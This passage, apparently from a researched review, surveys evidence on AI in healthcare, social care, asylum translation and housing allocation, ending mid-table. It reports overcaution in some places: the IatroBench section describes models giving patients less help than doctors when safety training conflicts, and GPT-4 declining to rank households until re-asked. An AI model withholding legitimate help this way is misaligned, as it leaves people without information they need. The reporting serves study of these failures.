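Both scorers found that patients got less than doctors on average, but they disagreed about which models gave patients less. The largest gap Claude found was in its own replies. It gave its replies to doctors very high scores, which would have widened the gap if they were too generous. The averages leave out a sixth model, GPT-5.2, which returned blank replies to a third of the doctors' questions. Two other models scored a sample of the replies and found gaps of +0.16 and +0.07, neither clearly different from zero.

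The scorers followed different rules about referrals. Claude checked each reply against a list of critical actions. Gemini was instructed to score a reply no higher than 1 if it offered at least one practical option, such as going to an emergency department that the patient hadn't ruled out. Claude found a harmful omission in 551 replies, and Gemini found none in 477 of those. Two physicians who graded 100 replies under Gemini's rule mostly agreed with Gemini. So the size of the problem depends heavily on whether a referral counts as help, and that depends on whether the person can act on it. An uninsured patient may not mention that an emergency visit would cost a month's wages.

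Eight pairs that Gringras examined action by action provide better evidence that caution plays a part. Some actions, such as providing the schedule, were likely to conflict with a model's safety training. On these, the models scored 69% when answering patients and 82% when answering doctors, with half credit for a partial answer. On the other actions, they scored 71% and 73%. Claude did this grading too, but general leniency towards the doctors' versions would have raised their scores on both kinds of action.

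IatroBench cannot show how often models withhold information in ordinary use, because one physician wrote the scenarios, the reference answers and the lists of critical actions, and kept only scenarios that had made at least four models cautious in early trials. The doctor's version also differs from the patient's in its wording, the kind of request it makes and at least one clinical detail, so some of the gap between answers to doctors and answers to patients may come from how doctors ask. Many of the imagined patients have trouble getting care, but the gap is between patients and doctors, so it doesn't show whether patients who lack access to care get worse answers than patients who have it.

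### Safety advice for abuse survivors

Standard advice can also be dangerous when an abuser notices that the victim is following it. In technology-facilitated abuse, a partner uses phones, trackers or shared accounts to watch, harass or control someone. Only about three specialist clinics in the United States help survivors of this abuse, so many survivors look for answers online.

For *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) collected questions from online forums and published research on survivors. They asked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for survivors, Ruth and Aimee, these questions. Two researchers checked the replies against sources such as domestic violence organisations.

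They found 86% of 268 replies inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe, although the figure in the paper's introduction is 81%. The share they considered unsafe ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The chatbots built for survivors, including Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, did no better than the general-purpose ones.

Most of the safety problems were missing warnings. The researchers recorded 80 cases in which a reply should have warned that changing a device or account could make the abuser escalate, and 88 in which it should have explained how to gather evidence without alerting him. The replies also contained false advice. In 21 cases, a model recommended a virtual private network, which hides a user's internet address, against spyware, account hijacking or harassment that it wouldn't stop. In five, a model suggested jamming GPS signals, which is illegal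 in the United States, or faking a phone's location.

Unlike NOHARM and IatroBench, this study included people from the group at risk. Prakash and colleagues surveyed 114 survivors about whether they could act on the advice. Some called the replies "overwhelmingly long" or said they couldn't afford what the model suggested, such as a radio-frequency detector for finding hidden devices. The researchers say these detectors are largely ineffective.

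The study shows that the advice was often poor, but it did not compare survivors with other users, so it does not show that survivors get worse advice than anyone else. The researchers also did not follow anyone who used the advice. They tested single replies from models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But survivors may also get worse replies than the researchers did, because the study's prompt told GPT-4o and Claude to put the survivor's safety first, which few people would think to do.

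### Deciding what is an emergency

Many people ask a chatbot whether a symptom can wait, a decision doctors call triage. Under-triage means treating a case as less urgent than it is, and over-triage means treating it as more urgent.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the service had rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. They wrote 60 short cases, each in 16 versions, and required the chatbot to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately.

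The 52% comes from only four of those cases. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each condition, one case includes test results and the other does not. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test on stroke, meningitis and two other classic emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 replies.

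*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other leading models on the same four cases, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
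| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% |

None of the replies behind the 50% figure told the patient to stay at home, although the figure looks like a replication of the original result. The replies typically advised seeing a clinician the same day, and going to an emergency department if certain signs appeared. The scoring had no level for this advice, so it counted as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of replies rated 20 of 23 as safe and disagreed that the asthma cases needed to go to an emergency department immediately.

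The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in conversation. This doesn't show that ChatGPT Health catches them reliably, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test it. The models they did test often made their advice depend on a measurement, such as a blood sugar or ketone reading. Someone with a meter at home can follow that advice immediately. In the ketoacidosis case, the models told patients who couldn't check to go to the emergency department, an instruction that matters most to people who can't afford the equipment.

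Ramaswamy and colleagues varied the patient's race and sex, and in some versions mentioned barriers such as a lack of insurance or transport. None of these had a significant effect. Under-triage was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but the true difference could be anywhere from about 8 points in Black patients' favour to 14 points against them, so the test doesn't settle whether race matters. The urgency of an asthma attack shouldn't depend on insurance, so an unchanged answer is medically right, but a single-letter answer can't show whether the chatbot would have helped an uninsured patient find care.

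Test results made a much larger difference. When ChatGPT Health was given only symptoms, it over-triaged 95% of the non-urgent cases, usually by recommending a doctor's visit to people who could stay at home. When it also had results such as blood tests and vital signs, it over-triaged 34%. People who rarely see a doctor are presumably less likely to have recent results. The researchers treat over-triage as the less dangerous error. That is true medically, but an unnecessary visit can cost an uninsured worker the fee and a day's pay.

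ChatGPT Health also has a banner directing people to a suicide helpline, but it did not appear reliably. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, it appeared in all 16 replies when the case described only his symptoms, and in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on the danger he was in.

Newer models still make triage errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how three of them handled breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, 4 of 50 replies from ChatGPT-5.5 recommended less urgent care than the patient needed, compared with 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. These figures compare models rather than groups of patients, so any extra risk to poorer people is again an assumption.

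Evidence from real use is more reassuring, but limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2% across studies of various tools. None of the studies reported a serious injury attributable to the software. However, one of them covered only 126 assessments, too few to detect a rare injury, and clinics may miss injuries to patients who stay at home, get worse and don't return.

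### Typing errors and tone

Patients describe the same illness in different ways, and a doctor is supposed to ignore the spelling. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether four models could do so. They took questions about cancer care and posts from a medical forum on Reddit, then changed the writing without changing the medical facts. A program inserted typing errors and extra spaces or removed capital letters. A language model rewrote some messages to sound unsure and others more dramatic.

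All these changes affected the advice. Recommendations about whether the patient could manage the problem at home shifted by about 7% with typing errors and 13% with dramatic language. Some shifts were toward less care, including for patients who needed it. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. The share of patients whom the models wrongly told to manage at home rose by about 2 percentage points with typing errors and about 6 with dramatic language.

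The researchers measured differences by sex directly, but they only simulated harm to people with limited English or little experience of computers. They intended the typing errors and spaces to represent these groups, though nobody from either group wrote a message. Someone who is learning English makes different mistakes from a program that swaps letters, and may also leave out a symptom because they don't know the word for it.

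A model's sensitivity to tone matters more because doctors seem to be less sensitive to it. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment advice more than clinicians did when the patient's gender or writing style changed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with ten physicians and five models. On the original cases, GPT-4o matched the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). When the patient wrote in a more emotional or colloquial way, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten points.

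A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers also looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority advice stayed the same:

| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

The physicians were steady here partly because the researchers had dropped the cases in which the physicians' majority view changed. The models' losses in accuracy are more informative, since they occurred on cases where the rewriting had made no difference to most physicians. MedGemma, a medical model, was the steadiest of the five models but also the least accurate on the original cases.

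The two studies by Gourabathina's group found errors in opposite directions. In the 2025 study, the models tended to recommend less care in response to the altered messages. In the 2026 study, the models recommended unnecessary visits, tests and referrals more often than physicians did, and altering the message often made this worse. The studies used different models and comparisons, so both results may be right. A missed referral and a needless one both harm a patient with little money. The later study varied only gender and tone, did not measure income, education or first language, and tested none of the leading models of 2026.

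### Race, income and housing

Other researchers have told models the patient's background directly. In the largest such test, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds and the same clinical facts. The models made more than 1.7 million recommendations in total, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the Mount Sinai hospital system's own account of the work.

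*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes how all nine models gave different advice to different groups. The models sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ more often for urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended advanced imaging, such as CT and MRI scans, more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines justified these differences.

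*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (2025) found a similar pattern for digestive complaints in 136,000 replies from ten models. The models were more likely to suggest a mental health assessment for homeless, unemployed and low-income patients. The odds for low-income patients were 1.49 times those for the comparison group. If models suggested an assessment for 20% of the comparison group, they would suggest one for about 27% of low-income patients with the same symptoms.

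The problem affects Chinese models as well as American ones. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025) tested three popular Chinese models and found that their answers varied with sex, ethnicity, income and insurance status, and less often with education. Qwen more often recommended transferring uninsured patients and suggested that women needed less pain medication. The biases differed between models and between tasks.

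These tests measured disadvantaged groups more directly than the other tests did, because the researchers changed the patient's social position and kept the medical facts the same. But they measured advice, not health outcomes. More care isn't always better. A mental health assessment could help a homeless patient with an unmet need, but it could also distract a doctor from a bowel disease. In the conversations that Kearney and colleagues studied, models were also more likely to advise most non-white users than white users to see a doctor, and it was just as unclear who was better off.

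The imaging result is more obviously connected with money. The models either failed the poorer patients, whose illness a doctor might have found sooner with a necessary scan, or wasted the richer patients' money on an unnecessary one.

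## Errors in records and assessments about people who may never see them

*Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to let her doctor use an AI scribe, a program that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. The letter that followed mentioned psychedelic mushrooms, which she had never taken. She found the mistake herself, but many people never read what professionals and officials write about them, so they have no chance to object.

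Suppose a man tells a disability assessor that he used to walk to the shops every day, and the software records that he still does. Once the assessor signs the note, later readers treat the statement as a professional's observation. A doctor copies it into a referral, and a tribunal that sees it in both documents takes the second as confirmation of the first. The man learns of the error only if somebody refuses him support and explains why, perhaps long after the recording has been deleted.

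### Invented sentences in transcripts

Whisper is a speech recognition system that OpenAI released in 2022. It writes transcripts one piece at a time, much as a language model does, and sometimes keeps writing when nobody is speaking.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens. The researchers used recorded interviews with 437 people in the United States, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. They cut the recordings into 13,140 clips of about ten seconds and ran them through Whisper in April and May 2023. Invented text usually changed from one run to the next, so they looked for clips whose two transcripts differed and contained more words than the speaker had said. They checked these by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4% of the total.

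One speaker described someone calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text harmful. Among all transcripts with invented text, 19% included violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% included made-up names, relationships or health conditions, and 8% included false signs of authority, such as links to websites. Some had more than one kind.

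Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the clips from people with aphasia and 1.2% of those from people without it. The gap was slightly wider, at 1.8% against 1.1%, when the researchers compared speakers of similar age, education and other characteristics. Pauses seem to explain at least part of the gap. About 41% of the audio from speakers with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. Once the researchers accounted for pauses and the number of words, aphasia no longer had a statistically clear effect. The researchers suspect that very old people and non-native speakers, who may also pause more, face the same problem, but did not test this.

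These rates apply to single clips, so the risk is higher for a whole interview. If inventions occurred independently, a 100-clip interview with a speaker who has aphasia would have an 82% chance of containing at least one, compared with 70% for other speakers. Inventions probably cluster in some recordings, which would lower both figures. But the method missed any invention that was identical in both runs, so the true rates may be higher.

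OpenAI seems to have fixed much of this fault. When Koenecke and colleagues reran the 187 clips in December 2023, only 12 still produced invented text. Nine of the 12 came from speakers with aphasia, but the numbers are too small to show whether the gap had widened. Systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text on the same clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those clips because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured its rivals. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) found that four other speech models produced text for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise.

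Newer versions of Whisper still write text when there is no speech. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) tested Whisper on sounds without any words. The large-v3 version wrote text for 40.3% of them, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) report in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* that the figure was 86.9% on another set of sounds. They cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal signals, with a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

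Neither percentage predicts how many errors a real interview would contain, since people talk for most of it. None of these later tests compared speakers with and without aphasia, so it is unknown whether the gap persists. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out that Whisper's faults can also spread, because developers have trained other speech models on its transcripts.

### Notes by AI scribes

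An AI scribe transcribes a conversation and uses a language model to turn it into a summary or a form, and it can introduce errors at either step. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found scribes getting drug names and diagnoses wrong, and that 27 of these products are in use.

The most detailed audit, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for possible errors, and models from different companies then tried to refute each one in two further checks. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Many of the errors concerned allergies, medication or the patient's identity. Two products described physical examinations in notes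 of telephone calls. In one of those calls, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note described the patient's rash as an examination finding.

Some of the errors might not occur in a clinic, where the software often already has the patient's name and the date. Without invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The share depends far more on how strict the checking is. The reviewing model confirmed 9.3% of a sample of suspected errors under strict instructions and 79% under more lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. Two doctors upheld nearly all the errors they were shown from the strict count, so the errors behind the lower figures are probably real. The audit did not compare groups of patients.

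Social workers have adopted similar tools quickly. One product was in use in 85 UK local authorities in 2025, according to Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, an article about a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body where Parker is an associate director. The institute's researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers in England and Scotland. One of the researchers, Oliver Bruff, presented the results in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

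One social worker found a passage about suicidal thoughts in a draft record, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation, and removed it before it reached the council's system. Others found the wrong people's names. Some drafts dwelt on the weather or a family's pets when the important matter was the distressing arguments between a child's parents. A social worker called her tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

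Some social workers check a draft line by line, while others spend two minutes on it. None said errors had stayed in their own records, but some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' records. Courts use such records to make decisions about families. If the false passage about suicidal thoughts had described a mother and stayed in her file, a judge could have counted it against her when deciding where her child should live. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* identifies many parallels in probation, where staff also write reports for courts.

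The interviews show what can go wrong but not how often. Councils mostly measure how much time the tools save, and few have the resources to check the quality of the records. Bruff notes academic evidence that the tools do worse with some accents, with speech impediments and with people whose first language isn't English, but the interviews did not measure this either.

The time savings are a real benefit. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland reported that its pilot saved each worker up to nine hours a week, and social workers told the institute they could pay more attention to families when they weren't taking notes. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool may produce records as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes, or better, though nobody in the study compared the two.

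### Care summaries that play down women's needs

A slight difference in emphasis is much harder for a social worker to notice than a sentence that nobody said. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, looked for such differences in summaries of real case notes from a London council. He had a model rewrite descriptions of 617 older people's needs with the gender reversed, then had four models summarise both versions. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma dated from 2024, and the other two models from 2019.

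Llama 3 showed no significant difference between men and women. Gemma often described a man's condition more directly than a woman's, even though the notes were otherwise the same:

| Gemma's summary for a man | Gemma's summary for a woman |
|---|---|
| Treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19 after a fall | Had "health complications" after a fall |
| Has a "complex medical history", no care package and poor mobility | Is independent "despite her limitations" and can manage her personal care |
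| Is unable to get out into the community | Manages her daily activities despite mobility and memory problems |
| Is underweight, and his doctor has told him to eat more | Has ongoing issues with her food intake |

These pairs are some of the most striking, but there were also differences across all the summaries. Gemma used roughly 5% more words on physical health and 8% more on mental health for men than for women. It used the word "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. These differences came mostly from omission. Rickman searched for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the four models had invented one.

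Gemma's summaries of women were also more positive in tone. This can disadvantage women because councils allocate care by need, and a woman who seems to be coping may wait longer or get fewer hours of help. Rickman found the pattern by comparing summaries of male and female versions of every file, but a manager who reads only the woman's summary has nothing to compare it with.

The study did not track how the summaries affected actual decisions, and a visit to the person's home might correct a misleading first impression. The models were small and the notes were under 500 words, so the bias could be larger or smaller with the models and full case files that councils use now. Llama 3's result suggests that a council could avoid this bias by testing models before it buys one.

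### Translation in asylum cases

Asylum seekers often depend on written statements in a language they can't read. Officials and judges compare those statements with what the person said in interviews, and they may treat a contradiction as a sign of lying. A mistranslated word can therefore damage the whole claim.

Andrew Deck described one such case for the news site Rest of World in 2023. A US court had rejected the claim of a Pashto-speaking woman from Afghanistan because her written statement didn't match her interviews. In the interviews, she had said that she went through one event alone, but the statement seemed to place other people with her. A translator who later read the papers found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

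The translator worked on that case in 2020, and Facebook's mistranslation of the Palestinian man's "good morning" also predates ChatGPT, so both cases are evidence about older machine translation. Language models can use the context of a whole document, which should help them keep track of who did what. But they can also add fluent sentences that have no basis in the original, and they remain much weaker in languages with little training text. An applicant who can't read the translation can't catch these errors, and requiring a person to certify it helps only if that person compares it with the original.

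These cases show that a mistranslation can affect an asylum claim or lead to an arrest, but not how often this happens or whether language models have made it more or less common. An applicant may be rejected because of a mistranslated pronoun and never learn of the error.

### Ranking homeless households

A model can also harm someone by misjudging their case, even when everything in their file is true. Many North American cities don't have enough housing support for everyone who needs it, so they score households by vulnerability and use the scores to help decide who gets support first. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi et al., 2025) tested whether language models could do this ranking.

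The researchers used questionnaires that homeless people in St. Louis had answered between 2021 and 2024, covering 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. A model read the answers of two households at a time and chose which should get the scarcer, more intensive kind of housing. The researchers sampled about 40% of all possible pairs and combined the choices into a full ranking. They then repeated the process with the same model and data.

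The table shows how closely the two rankings agreed. A score of 1 means an identical order, and 0 means no relationship.

| | Llama 3 8B | DeepSeek 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 |

A family near the top of one list could be almost anywhere on the next. The rankings also had little relation to the two official scores used in St. Louis, with agreement between −0.20 and 0.22.

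Low agreement between runs of the same model is a more serious problem than disagreement with the official scores, because it means that housing would be allocated partly by chance. A model that disagreed with the official scores could conceivably be fairer, since those scores are disputed and critics say that one of them is biased against some groups. The official scores also predicted poorly which families and young people caseworkers actually helped, as did the models' rankings.

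This result may not apply to larger models. The questionnaires were confidential, so the researchers used them only with small models that could run on their own computers. They tested larger models, including GPT-4, on ten published pairs of simplified household profiles. Those models mostly made the same choice each time they were given the same pair, but they chose the needier household in some pairs and the one with better prospects in others. GPT-4 at first declined to choose on the grounds that it wasn't qualified, and the researchers repeated the request until it did.

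The instructions may matter too, because they mentioned household need but did not explain how St. Louis weighs illness, time without a home or other risks. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) cites a more encouraging audit by Lee and colleagues, in which further training on summaries of caseworkers' notes could make predictions of housing placements more accurate and fairer.

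### Predicting the wrong thing in child welfare

Zhang and Coston's own experiment is about software that language models write for others to use. When someone calls a child-welfare hotline, a worker decides whether to investigate. An agency may want a program that estimates how likely a child is to come to harm if nobody investigates. The obvious way to build one is to train it on past cases to predict whether the child was reported again within six months.

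But past decisions affected those outcomes. If an investigation brought a family help that worked, the records show no further report, and the program learns to rate children in such families as low risk. This can reverse the order of priority. Suppose, for example, that an investigation always reduces the chance of another report to 20%.

| | Type A families | Type B families |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 100 | 100 |
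| Risk of another report without an investigation | 60% | 40% |
| Children whose cases workers investigated | 80 | 20 |
| Later reports among those children | 16 | 4 |
| Later reports among the rest | 12 of 20 | 32 of 80 |
| Rate in the records | 28% | 36% |

A program trained on all the records would rank type B families as the riskier group. It could predict the recorded outcomes accurately and still send investigators to the wrong homes, because it was predicting the wrong target. In the notation that Zhang and Coston use, the agency needs the first of these quantities and gets the second:

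risk without an investigation = E[Y(0) | X]

risk under past decisions = E[Y | X]

Here X is what the agency knows about the child, Y is whether another report followed, and Y(0) is whether another report would have followed without an investigation. One remedy is to train the program only on cases that nobody investigated. In the example, this gives the correct risks of 60% and 40%.

Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write such a program, 30 times for each version of the request. They tested six models in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September. The table shows how often the code had the right target.

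| What the request included | Six earlier models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| The task and the data only | 0% | 23% |
| A plain description of how investigations affect outcomes and when workers would use the predictions | 51% | 100% |
| The exact target, the assumption behind it and the method | 99% | 100% |

Without guidance, Opus 5.5 chose the right target in 24 of 30 attempts and Claude Fable 5.1 in seven of 30, while the other three newer models did so in three of 90 combined. A plain description of the setting fixed the problem in the newer models, so they seem to have the necessary knowledge but often fail to apply it unprompted. Results were similar for a programme that gives extra care to patients with complex needs, where the newer models succeeded in 2% of attempts without guidance and 99% with the plain description.

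In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare replies, the explanation acknowledged the problem but the code did not solve it. Of these 86 replies, 63 included a warning that the predictions did not show the risk without an investigation. An analyst who read the explanation would probably notice the problem, but a hotline worker who later saw only a score would not.

The researchers used artificial child-welfare records and judged the code without running it, so no real family was affected. They also did not test whether agencies write requests as bare as the one that caused most of the failures.

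Even the right code relies on the assumption that uninvestigated cases resemble investigated ones in every important way that the data leave out. The records can't prove this. If workers tended to investigate when a caller sounded frightened, and nobody recorded the caller's tone, the program would still underestimate the danger to those children. When Zhang and Coston told the newer models which method to use, only 36% of the child-welfare replies mentioned any such assumption.

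## Is imperfect help better than the help people have now?

To find out whether a flawed chatbot helps people, researchers need to know what would have happened to them without it, as Zhang and Coston argue about child welfare. Nobody can observe the same person both with and without the chatbot, so the usual method is to give it to a randomly chosen half of a group of similar people, then compare the two halves' decisions or, better, their outcomes. The model's test score doesn't show whether it helps, because a correct reply is useful only to someone who gets it, recognises it as correct and acts on it.

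The result also depends on what the comparison group has instead of a chatbot. People with no help may do nothing, and doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases in NOHARM. Most people with a phone can search the web. Some will reach a nurse, a caseworker or a legal aid lawyer, who may be rushed and will sometimes be wrong. A chatbot might be better than doing nothing, no better than a web search and worse than a caseworker.

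### The Oxford trial

The best-known test with members of the public is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, which Bean, Payne and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. They recruited 1,298 adults who roughly matched the UK population and gave each of them one or two of ten invented medical problems. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose what to do, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each case, and four others had listed the conditions that might explain it.

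The researchers randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the internet before it answers) or a control group. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
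| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' odds. If a third of the chatbot users succeeded, then about 47% of the control group did. The control group was also more likely to name the most serious possibilities. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they chose what to do, and most people chose wrongly with or without a chatbot.

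The trial found that these chatbots were no improvement on what people already do at home. It didn't compare them with physicians, so it didn't test the claim by Rebecca Payne, the GP who was the study's lead medical practitioner, that "AI just isn't ready to take on the role of the physician" (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*), though she may be right.

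The table shows two points at which people lost the right answer. Some lost it because they didn't tell the model enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the person added more symptoms later. Doctors are trained to ask for missing information, but these models often answered using only what they had been told.

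More was lost after the model replied. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% were relevant. People then listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than by picking at random from the model's suggestions. One reason given for trusting a reply was that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

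Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different cases than people did. This result adds to the doubt about the gains from conversation on the Public Benefits Bench, which also used a simulated user.

Nobody in the trial was ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it better or might panic. The control group could search the web, so the result doesn't cover people who would otherwise do nothing. The result is also an average for the general public, and people with weaker English or less schooling could do better or worse.

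### Newer models and better questions

The Oxford participants used models from 2024. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have repeated the trial with real people using newer models and a control group without one. The triage tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues used newer models but no human users, so they could not have detected either of the losses that Bean and colleagues found.

The closest thing to a follow-up study addresses the first loss. In *SymptomAI*, a Google study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five chatbots, all running on Google's Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis the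 user reported getting from a clinician. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let users lead.

This suggests that making the chatbot ask questions can recover much of what people leave out. It doesn't show that users end up better informed, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot. Only the 1,228 people who reported a clinician's diagnosis could count towards the accuracy figures, so anyone who never managed to see a clinician was excluded.

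The lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations. Those clinicians could not examine the patient or ask their own questions, so their task was harder than in an ordinary appointment.

In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, also from Google, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 802 US adults either a plain chatbot or one that led them through a structured preparation for a medical appointment. They found that the structured one helped more. Again, no group went without a chatbot, and the tool was for people who were going to see a clinician anyway.

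### AI Consult in Nairobi

A model's advice might be more useful to someone with medical training. Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, most of them in low- and middle-income areas. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree. Vyonne Njeri, one of these officers, says her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

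Penda's software, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice the officer can ignore, and red for a warning the officer must acknowledge. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy who Njeri thought had a cold. A yellow alert appeared, with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a sound that suggested a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. She says he would have gone home without the alert.

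*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinical officers at each clinic access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which officers had it, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

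The figures also imply that the officers often made mistakes without AI. If AI prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits, and that was a 16% reduction, the error rate fell from about 35% of visits to 29%. By the same calculation, the rate of treatment errors fell from about 57% to 49%. The raters counted only errors they considered clinically meaningful, although two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether there had been one. When errors are this common, a tool can be wrong fairly often and still improve care.

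OpenAI makes the model, paid for this study, selected the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and another ten worked for Penda. The raters did not know which officers had the tool, which guards against bias in their scores. But they judged written notes, and a tool that prompts officers to write fuller notes could make care look better than it was.

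The improvement depended on more than the model. In the first month, officers often left red warnings unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then made the software faster, coached its staff and showed officers how they compared with colleagues. A clinic that bought the same model without doing any of this might have gained very little.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they hadn't improved, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached fewer than four in ten patients for this follow-up.

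*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial, led by researchers in Kenya and the UK and funded by the Gates Foundation. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. It mainly measured patients' outcomes, counting treatment failures within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that had not gone away.

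| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
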